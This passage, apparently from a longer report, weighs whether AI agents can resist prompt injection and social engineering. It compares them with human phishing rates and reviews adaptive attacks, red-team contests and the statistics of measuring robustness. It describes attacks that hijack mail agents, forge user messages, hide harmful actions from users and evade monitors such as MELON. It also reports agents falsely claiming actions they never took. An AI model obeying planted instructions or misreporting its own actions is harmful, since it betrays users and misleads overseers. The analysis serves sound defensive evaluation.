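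This rules out a low failure rate, since a filter that accepts nearly all innocent prompts must also accept nearly all the disguised ones. But this holds only for a model that someone has built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived. They reply that contrived flaws have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, which cost its victims more than $60 million. That is a fair warning to anyone who relies on filters, but it is no reason to think an ordinary assistant has this flaw.

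Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, even filters with more computing power than the model. Their work concerns harmful requests, but a filter on incoming mail would face the same difficulty with hidden puzzles. The proofs cover only filters outside the model, so developers who want to train the model itself to resist manipulation could cite them in support.

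### Two emails that look the same

Other proofs address prompt injection directly. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* requires a model's decisions about tools, memory and refusals to depend only on what outside text means, not on its wording or encoding. Training can include only a finite number of wordings, so it can't certify that the model will handle all the others correctly. The paper then concludes that the model must fail on at least one of them, but this doesn't follow, because a model can handle every wording correctly even if training can't guarantee it.

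In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. They prove that it can't make every output safe if it preserves the model's usefulness and small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. The proof rules out only complete safety, and it doesn't apply to training or new architectures.

Sceptics get more help from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an employee emails an office's assistant to ask for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. In one case he has. In another, the email is identical and the claim is a lie. If the assistant has no way to check, it must pay with the same probability *q* in both cases. The share of liars it pays and the share of honest claimants it turns away then add up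 to

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

To limit its payments to 1% of liars, the assistant would have to refuse 99% of honest claimants. In this situation, it can't achieve a low failure rate without becoming useless. Separating instructions from data wouldn't help, because the lie contains no command. Training a model to ignore planted commands may not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed the assistant had authority to reply, and a version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%.

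The impossibility holds only while the assistant can't check the claim, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how often that happens. If the office records approvals in a system that the claimant can't alter, the assistant can look them up.

The same caution applies to their most striking experiment. An attacker model wrote and revised emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, at least one of up to 45 attempts got the assistant to send an email, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was forging an earlier message from the user. A search of the user's sent mail would have exposed the forgery, so the experiment is better evidence that assistants verify claims poorly than that manipulation cannot be ruled out.

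### Statements by officials and experts

The best-known public statements of this case rest mainly on how language models work. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, and he doesn't present it as a proof.

David C also fears that companies are repeating the mistake made with SQL injection as they build language models into most of their applications. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases were a core part of many websites. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. If a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

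Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. The post described an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker had found against Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a more resistant version and kept the product on the market. The company hopes to make attacks rarer and more expensive, until people can trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

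Critics accepted OpenAI's admission but rejected the conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison with scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses that education can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. This overstates the difference, since developers also train models to resist manipulation, and a forged approval can deceive an assistant much as it would deceive a clerk. The argument that OpenAI is responsible for the fix is stronger, because users can't retrain the assistant themselves. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense yet for everyday users.

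Bruce Schneier, a widely read security writer, made the strongest claim in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). He wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. He linked to a paper in support, but a reader objected that the paper was about jailbreaks and that models with a different architecture might avoid the problem.

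If the reader described the paper correctly, it doesn't prove Schneier's general claim. The other proofs don't either, because each depends on conditions that some systems won't meet, such as a purpose-built model or a claim that nobody can check. Another reader argued that two parties who share a secret can always hide messages from an observer. Ball and colleagues prove a version of this, but the model must share a secret with the attacker, and an office assistant has no reason to share one. Schneier's statement is a reasonable forecast for current models, but nobody has proved it for all possible ones.

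### What sceptics would withhold

The Decoder finds it hard to justify using agents for high-stakes tasks such as banking or handling confidential documents. Deep and colleagues focus on who controls the input, and would let only trusted internal staff use AI systems for sensitive operations until the defences have been verified. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between the developers Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use the company's payment system, because the stranger can't.

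David C also suggests that developers estimate the stakes by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. Suppose an assistant saves an office £10,000 a year and can make payments from an account that holds £500,000. If a successful attack would empty the account, the assistant is worth having only if the chance of that is below 2% a year. Against someone who makes one independent attempt a day, the success rate per attempt would have to stay below about one in 18,000. The lowest single-attempt rate that Schneier quoted was 0.2%, for Claude Opus 5. Few offices face such a capable attacker every day, but that rate is more than 30 times the limit.

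A cap on payments changes the result. If a person must approve any further payments once the assistant has paid out £2,000 in a year, the most it can lose is a fifth of what it saves. Reversibility has a similar effect, because a bank can sometimes recall a payment but nobody can recall a leaked email. The table applies these criteria to the three running examples.

| Work | Who controls the input? | What could a success cost? | What a sceptic might withhold |
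|---|---|---|---|
| Loan screening | Applicants, though the bank can check some of their figures | A bad loan, which is hard to recover after payment | Final decisions on large loans |
| Paper review | The author, almost entirely | A wrong acceptance, which editors can reverse before publication | The verdict, but not checks of references or formatting |
| Handling mail | Anyone who knows the address | Leaked mail, which nobody can recall, or a false payment | Sending and paying, but not sorting or drafting |

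Sceptics prefer simpler software such as the bank's screener, which has no instructions to hijack. Paper review is harder to classify because editors can correct a bad verdict in time, which favours using AI, but the author controls nearly everything the AI reads, which counts against it.

OpenAI recommends a mild form of withholding too. It advises users to keep Atlas logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require.

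### Locks, banks and other designs

One reply is that locks and banks offer no guarantees either. Burglars can pick locks, and banks stay open despite losing money to fraud every year. Most computers have a similar weakness. They store programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as a program. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* estimates that a mature set of defences took about three decades to develop, and that none of them was enough alone. Organisations used computers for important work throughout that time. The lack of a guarantee is therefore not enough reason to withhold work, especially as resistance to manipulation improves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's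 own tests.

Sceptics can answer that a burglar must break into each house separately, while one good attack may work on every copy of a popular assistant. A bank can also limit withdrawals and spread its losses over many customers. The comparison with locks and banks is therefore persuasive when losses are capped or reversible, but much less so for an assistant with full access to one person's mail and money.

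Developers can also point out that some of the proofs, such as the inseparability result, apply only to designs they could replace. A design that kept instructions and data apart might prevent the assistant from ever treating planted text as a command, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether the department head had approved the refund. It could check the office's records, but an AI reviewer has no similar record of an experiment that only the author has run.

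## The case for holding AI to the standard set for people

Defenders of a human standard argue that it is enough for an AI system to be as hard to manipulate as the person it replaces, if it is subject to similar checks. Forgers deceive loan clerks, litigants have bribed judges, and a human referee, like an AI one, usually can't check an experiment that only the author has run. People still trust these professions because institutions catch some of the failures. A second clerk signs off on large loans, an appeal court can overturn a corrupt judgment, and a journal can retract a paper.

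This fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim about inherited requirements quite well. A system that takes over a clerk's work inherits the requirements only as strictly as they applied to clerks, and banks never required clerks to be impossible to fool.

OpenAI applies a version of the same idea when it aims for an agent that people can trust like a security-aware colleague. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering (manipulation through impersonation, false trust or pressure) better than a human agent would, but adds that this is not always feasible or cost-effective, depending on the application. This expectation is a forecast, and anyone choosing between a clerk and a current model needs to know how easily each can be tricked.

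### How often employees fall for phishing

The best evidence on people comes from phishing, in which a fraudulent email poses as a legitimate one so that the reader will click a link or give up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, which sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, drawn from a set of ten. The share who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for a supposed change to the vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once.

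Training made little difference. Four groups saw training material whenever they clicked, while a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may partly explain the small effect.

Other large field studies had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one email each to 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails and 15.0% of hard ones, and neither of two kinds of training had a significant effect. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training people when they clicked could make them more susceptible.

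There is also some evidence that training works. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility to phishing within six to eight months at a company with more than 1,300 employees. But the whole workforce took part, apparently with no untrained group for comparison, so easier emails could account for some of the fall. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier experiment on 355 university staff and students in which 7.5% responded to a phishing email after mindfulness training, compared with 13.4% after training in rules. Some kinds of training may therefore help, but the common kinds don't seem to help much, which weakens The Decoder's argument that education can repair human weaknesses but not a model's.

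Organisations resist manipulation better than their individual members do. In 36% to 55% of the campaigns in Rozema and Davis's study, somebody reported the phishing email before anybody clicked. Lain and colleagues also found that staff reports detect new campaigns quickly. An office that replaced all its clerks with one model would lose the early warning from whichever clerk noticed first, unless it built a substitute.

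### Persuasion and scams aimed at models

Models respond to some of the techniques that work on people. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested principles of persuasion such as authority and commitment on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used three newer reasoning models and 126,000 conversations about making regulated drugs. Each persuasive prompt had a matched control of similar length and tone. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, and every principle had some effect on every model.

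The smaller increase suggests progress, but both the models and the request had changed. In *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. Neither experiment included human participants, so they show that persuasion works on models, but not whether it works better on models than on people. They also test jailbreaks, not deception by outsiders.

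Two later benchmarks come closer to the mail assistant's situation. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model posed as a relative, colleague or official and tried to talk an agent into sending money or revealing credentials. On 160 Chinese-language tasks, the scam succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Every model checked fewer than a third of the attacker's verifiable claims.

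In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six email agents phishing messages from old public collections, and the agents caught every one. The researchers then had a language model write new phishing emails, revising its instructions based on how each agent responded. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did fairly well, but the other four did much worse. In a test of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the new emails and complied with more than 45%, by clicking, disclosing information or drafting an unsafe reply.

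There appears to be no study that sends the same phishing emails to employees and to agents, so that 45% can't be compared directly with the 10% or so of employees who click. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human rates of 9% to 20% with email agents that failed more than 97% of the time. But the 97% came from standing instructions that the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail, and someone who only sends an email can't choose those instructions. Also, nobody had revised the hospital's emails month after month to find what worked best on its nurses.

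### The same trick for both

Researchers have directly compared how people and AI agents respond to dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave people and agents tasks such as buying flowers for under $30, on 600 generated pages and 100 real ones. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and compared five agents with 29 people, most of whom believed the designs were part of the sites.

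| Test | People who fell for the design | Agents that did |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, real pages | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, live websites | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |

The two studies found almost the same rates for people, so they disagree about the agents. Both used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the models alone can't explain the difference. The study designs probably matter more. Cuvin and colleagues made their generated pages harder after watching an agent attempt them, which may have favoured tricks that work on agents. False signs of popularity fooled their agents at least 60% of the time, while the agents in SusBench avoided such signs more than 90% of the time. But the 29 young, well-educated shoppers in SusBench are too few to establish that people and agents are equally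 susceptible. Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. If that finding still holds for newer models, it counts against OpenAI's expectation.

A better comparison between AI and people would be difficult to run. Reviewers criticised *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) for having no human baseline. The response was that a true baseline would need a representative sample of the population and a study that didn't make participants suspicious. A task score can also miss one way people protect themselves. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points out that people often give up on a frustrating page, which lets them avoid the dark pattern.

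### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Even if the evidence showed that a model and a clerk fall for a certain trick equally often, the human standard would still have a problem, because copies of a model don't differ from one another the way clerks do.

If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 3% chance of falling for a trick, on average 30 of them will, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4. The chance that 60 or more fall for it is below one in a million. If the work is done instead by 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 3% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it fall for the trick, the average is still 30. But there is a 97% chance that no copies fall for it and a 3% chance that all 1,000 do.

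Real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* is the number of workers, *p* the chance that each one falls and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation is

√( *n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*] )

Clerks, like copies of an AI model, aren't fully independent, since they share training, habits and interests such as holidays. If each of 1,000 clerks has a 3% chance of being fooled, a correlation of only 0.1 between them raises the standard deviation of the number fooled from about 5 to 54. At the click rates from the hospital's phishing test, 1,000 employees would produce about 18 clicks on one email and 308 on another. But more than two-thirds of employees didn't click on even the most effective email.

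Randomness in how models choose their words makes the result less all-or-nothing. In OpenAI's example, an attack worked half the time, so the same email can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Suppose the model has a 6% chance of having a flaw that works half the time. The attack again succeeds on 30 copies on average, but if the flaw exists, it succeeds on about 500 copies instead of 1,000. The randomness helps less if the attacker can send the email again, because a second independent attempt would bring the total to about 750.

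An attacker can also practise on his own subscription to the same model and then send only a trick that has worked on it. A swindler who rehearsed on 100 bank clerks would spend time and take a risk on each attempt, and some of the clerks would report him. Users who switch to another model may still be vulnerable, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

Punishment also works differently on a model than on a person. A clerk offered a bribe has to weigh it against losing her job and perhaps going to prison. A model has no use for a bribe, which is an advantage, but no penalty makes it more careful. Penalties have to fall on the attacker or the companies involved instead. It may be unclear which company should answer for a loss, because the office that chose the assistant, the firm that built it and the firm that trained the model inside it can each blame the others.

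### Patches, logs, variety and insurance

Defenders of the human standard reply that copies have advantages too. When a developer finds a flaw, one update can fix every copy, whereas the hospital's months of training gained 1.7 points. In the SEA tests by He and colleagues, adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4's system prompt reduced successful scams from 18.1% to 0.6%, or from 29 of the 160 tasks to one. The benchmark doesn't count honest requests that a more cautious agent refuses, so the results don't show whether the instructions also made the agent less useful. The fix was also narrow, since the same instructions reduced the success rate only from 68.8% to 45.0% when the attacker added planted commands to the conversation. Someone also has to discover a flaw before it can be patched, and by then all the copies may have been exploited.

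Logs make discovery faster. An office can record everything an assistant reads and does, then search every inbox for the email that fooled one copy. The record of actions should come from the software that carried them out, not from the assistant's own account, which can be false. Across the same 160 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done something it had not done. One agent in the tests said it had called the police when it had not used any tool.

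Using several models makes total failure less likely but smaller failures more common. If an office divides its 1,000 assistants equally among four models, each with an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance that at least one group of 250 fails rises from 3% to about 11%, but the chance that all four fail is less than one in a million. Some evidence suggests that models fail differently. Planted commands made the scams far more successful against GPT-5.4, but against Opus 4.6 the success rate dropped from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because a blunt command gave the scam away. The calculation is too optimistic when the same attack works on more than one model.

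Insurance and clear liability could partly substitute for robustness. A customer can reasonably use an assistant that someone will occasionally fool if she trusts the developer or an insurer to repay every false payment. But repayment is harder to guarantee when every customer's assistant has the same flaw. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 offices for £10,000 each, and each office has a 3% chance of a loss each year. If the losses are independent, claims come to about £300,000 a year, give or take £54,000. If one shared flaw causes them all, claims are zero in most years and £10 million in three years out of 100. At a premium of £300 per office, the average cost, one bad year uses up 33 years of premiums. An insurer would probably limit how many customers of one model it covers, or exclude such losses.

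Insurers can also demand precautions, but they may demand the wrong ones. According to SC Media, Christian Dameff, one of the hospital trial's researchers, noted that cyber insurance often requires phishing training, which had little effect in the trial. Money also can't make up for some harms, such as a leaked email or an unfair review.

### Where the standard is too low or too high

Whether "as good as a person" is good enough depends on the person. The average hospital employee is a poor standard for a system that guards the mail of thousands of people, given that more than half of the workforce clicked a phishing link within eight months. Some 44% never clicked, although a few may not have read the emails. If a developer can make every copy as careful as the best employee, there is little reason to settle for the average one. OpenAI's standard of a "security-aware colleague" is already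 above the average.

The human standard is also too low when an AI system works faster or has wider powers than a human clerk. A clerk who handles 40 loan files a day can approve at most 40 forged ones in that time, while an AI screener with the same error rate might approve thousands overnight. To keep the possible loss the same, the bank has to make the screener harder to fool or cap how much it can approve before a person reviews its decisions.

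The standard can be too high if it requires AI to match people on every trick. Suppose forgeries cost a bank 1% of its lending with clerks and 0.5% with an AI screener, but half the screener's losses come from crude tricks that no clerk would fall for. The bank is still better off with the screener, as long as it can stop a run of losses when one of those tricks spreads. A human standard can also be too strict where no person would have done the work. A small charity that can't afford anyone to sort its mail may gain from an assistant that is easier to fool than a secretary, provided that sorting is all the assistant can do.

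## Whether resistance can be measured well enough to rely on

A bank that wants its AI screener to be as hard to fool as its clerks has to check that it is, and an office that can tolerate occasional mistakes by its mail assistant has to know how often they will happen. Any standard short of a guarantee therefore depends on measuring resistance to manipulation, and researchers have a long record of overestimating that resistance.

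### Defences that passed their own tests

The earliest evidence comes from image recognition. In the years after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, researchers proposed many defences, which usually seemed to work in their tests. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. The next year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many such tests had misled people. An attack on an image network usually follows the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker's program, so it could no longer find the harmful changes and the defence passed. The changes still existed, and a modified program found them.

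The lesson was that a test is convincing only if the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts the attack to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers overlooked this lesson when they turned to language models. Many tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose search with little computation. This is partly because language is harder to search. A program that uses little computation can find adversarial images better than any person can, but automated attacks on language models are slow, and skilled people often do better. One standard method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token ending to a prompt.

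Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attack: following gradients, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, repeatedly altering the most promising attempts, and running a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the automated method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the share of test cases in which that method succeeded.

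| Type of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
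| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The figure for Meta-SecAlign was 2%, and Data Sentinel's developers found that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded. MELON failed in a typical way. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Once the attacker knew about this check, the search quickly found attacks that worked only in the first run.

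These percentages don't predict how often attacks on an ordinary office would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, and did not measure how much that would cost. Their attack on the filters also used each filter's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not see. The tests also differed between defences, so the table doesn't rank them. But the study shows that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of robustness.

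Even an adaptive test can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken, as Nasr and colleagues put it, and how much that failure means depends on how hard the testers tried. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every one. A developer who ran only the search would have judged nearly a third of those scenarios safe.

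### A contest in which the user must notice nothing

A much larger contest tested commercial models directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks, making about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models on their developers' behalf, ran the contest with British and American government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

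Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through a task and let the participant fill in part of one outside document, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent mail marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

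This second requirement affects how much anyone can learn from experience. An office that judges its assistant by the number of complaints will not count attacks that nobody noticed, so a lack of complaints may mean only that the attacks were hidden. However, the contest tested concealment by having a language model score the replies, not by showing them to real users, and a busy office worker might notice more or less than the model did.

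Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting scenarios gives a less comfortable picture. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round.)

The overall rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, so a company could accurately advertise either figure.

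Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the prize money and time were limited, and participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate as they made more attempts, so they had not run out of ideas. Attackers with more to gain might succeed more often.

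The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, presenting the situation as a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Attacks that work on the strongest model are more informative but the hardest to collect.

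### The results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, contains some of the most detailed results any developer has released. One benchmark builds on Gray Swan's contest, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5.

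Anthropic tested its own models without extra protections and rival models through public services that may have had some. Any difference in safeguards should therefore have helped the rivals, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A better reason for caution is that the benchmark replays attacks people had developed against other models, without adapting them to Opus 5, and the contest showed how poorly such attacks can carry over to a stronger model. When the card came out, Anthropic was still setting up a programme to pay people to attack Opus 5 directly.

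A second set of results covers agents that use a web browser. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks for 129 web environments, and each model faced ten attempts per environment. The safeguards were probes that inspect incoming material and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows results with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
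|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |

Attacks succeeded about 32 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is the more capable model, so capability alone doesn't explain resistance. Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their contest. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were only slightly harder to manipulate, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

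Sonnet 5 was less resistant than Mythos 5 on other tests. When the agents operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded in 2.25% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 0.82% on Mythos 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. Because the ranking of the two models depends on the test, an office should look for results on the kind of work it has in mind.

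Newer models have improved on the best scores, but it is still unclear how to interpret them. Gray Swan began publishing its own results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan has since moved to a second version of the benchmark, so these figures may not be comparable with those from July.

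Argon's 2.3% is also far lower than the rate in the earlier experiment with agent swarms, where attackers who kept revising their attacks got past the same model 34% of the time. The scenarios were different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be a serious risk to assume that a determined attacker would succeed only 2.3% of the time.

### Fifteen attempts are not fifteen independent chances

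If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 38%

The measured figure was 20.0%. The shortfall means that successes cluster in some scenarios, which are much easier to break than others. An attacker's later attempts often target scenarios that have already been broken or never will be.

A simple model shows how strong the clustering might be. Suppose a share *f* of scenarios is vulnerable, each attempt on those succeeds with chance *q*, and the rest never fail. The two published figures then require

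*f* *q* = 0.031 and *f* × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>15</sup>] = 0.20

The solution is *f* ≈ 22% and *q* ≈ 14%. On this model, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed in about 22% of scenarios, compared with 96% if the attempts were independent.

Real scenarios don't divide so neatly, but the model does well on Anthropic's earlier figures for repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. Fitted to the success rates for one and ten attempts, it predicts a rate of 61% for a hundred, and the measured rate was 63%. If the attempts were independent, the predicted rate would be 99%.

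When successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, the average success rate overstates the risk for most users and understates it for some. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with its reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All the successes fell in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5% per attempt. If the 0.54% rate had applied independently to every attempt, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. An office whose daily work resembles the one vulnerable scenario faces 14 times the published average risk, while an office whose work resembles the others may face very little.

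Whether failures are counted per scenario or per attempt can also change a comparison. In the browser test without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in nine, too small a difference to be meaningful. But Opus 5 failed four times as often per attempt, because attacks that worked on it tended to work repeatedly.

None of these calculations applies to an attacker who learns, because a scenario that never fails against a fixed set of attacks may still fail against a new attack.

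### What zero successes can show

With safeguards on, nobody broke any of the 129 browser scenarios on Opus 5. Suppose the true share of scenarios in which such attacks would succeed is *p*. The chance of testing 129 of them and seeing no success is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/129</sup> ≈ 2.3%

The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a weakness in up to about one scenario in 43. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this limit. To show that fewer than one scenario in a thousand is vulnerable, testers would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

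Ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence, as the clustering shows, so counting the 1,290 attempts instead would give a limit that is too low, at 0.23%.

Even the 2.3% holds only if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic selected them so that the agent always saw the attack, which makes them harder than ordinary browsing. But ten attempts is a small number, and Anthropic does not report whether the red-teamers revised their attacks to beat the safeguards and not just the model. This matters because Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences by adapting their attacks to them. The published browser results also omit how often the safeguards blocked something harmless. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios cannot establish that.

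Willison (2026) describes a second, longer but narrower run of failed attacks, in a public challenge to make an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, though the volume of mail led Google to suspend the account. If the attempts were independent, the success rate is probably below one in 2,000. But they all targeted one assistant, with one secret and one set of written rules against revealing it, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the same assistant would pay a false invoice.

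These limits matter for the office whose assistant saves £10,000 a year and can pay out of an account holding £500,000. At one attempt a day, the office needed fewer than about one in 18,000 attempts to succeed. To support that figure, testers would have to watch about 54,000 independent and realistic attempts fail, and no published test comes close. If the office kept only £50,000 within the assistant's reach, it could tolerate a success rate ten times as high, about one in 1,800, and roughly 5,400 failures would be enough. Limiting what an assistant can do therefore makes its resistance easier to verify and reduces the loss from a failure.

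### Who does the measuring

Most published results come from organisations with an interest in them. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 itself, including the browser test, and chose the scenarios, the number of attempts and when to publish. Nothing suggests that it misreported anything, and it published unfavourable figures for its own products, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5, but a developer that tests its own model also decides when to stop looking for weaknesses.

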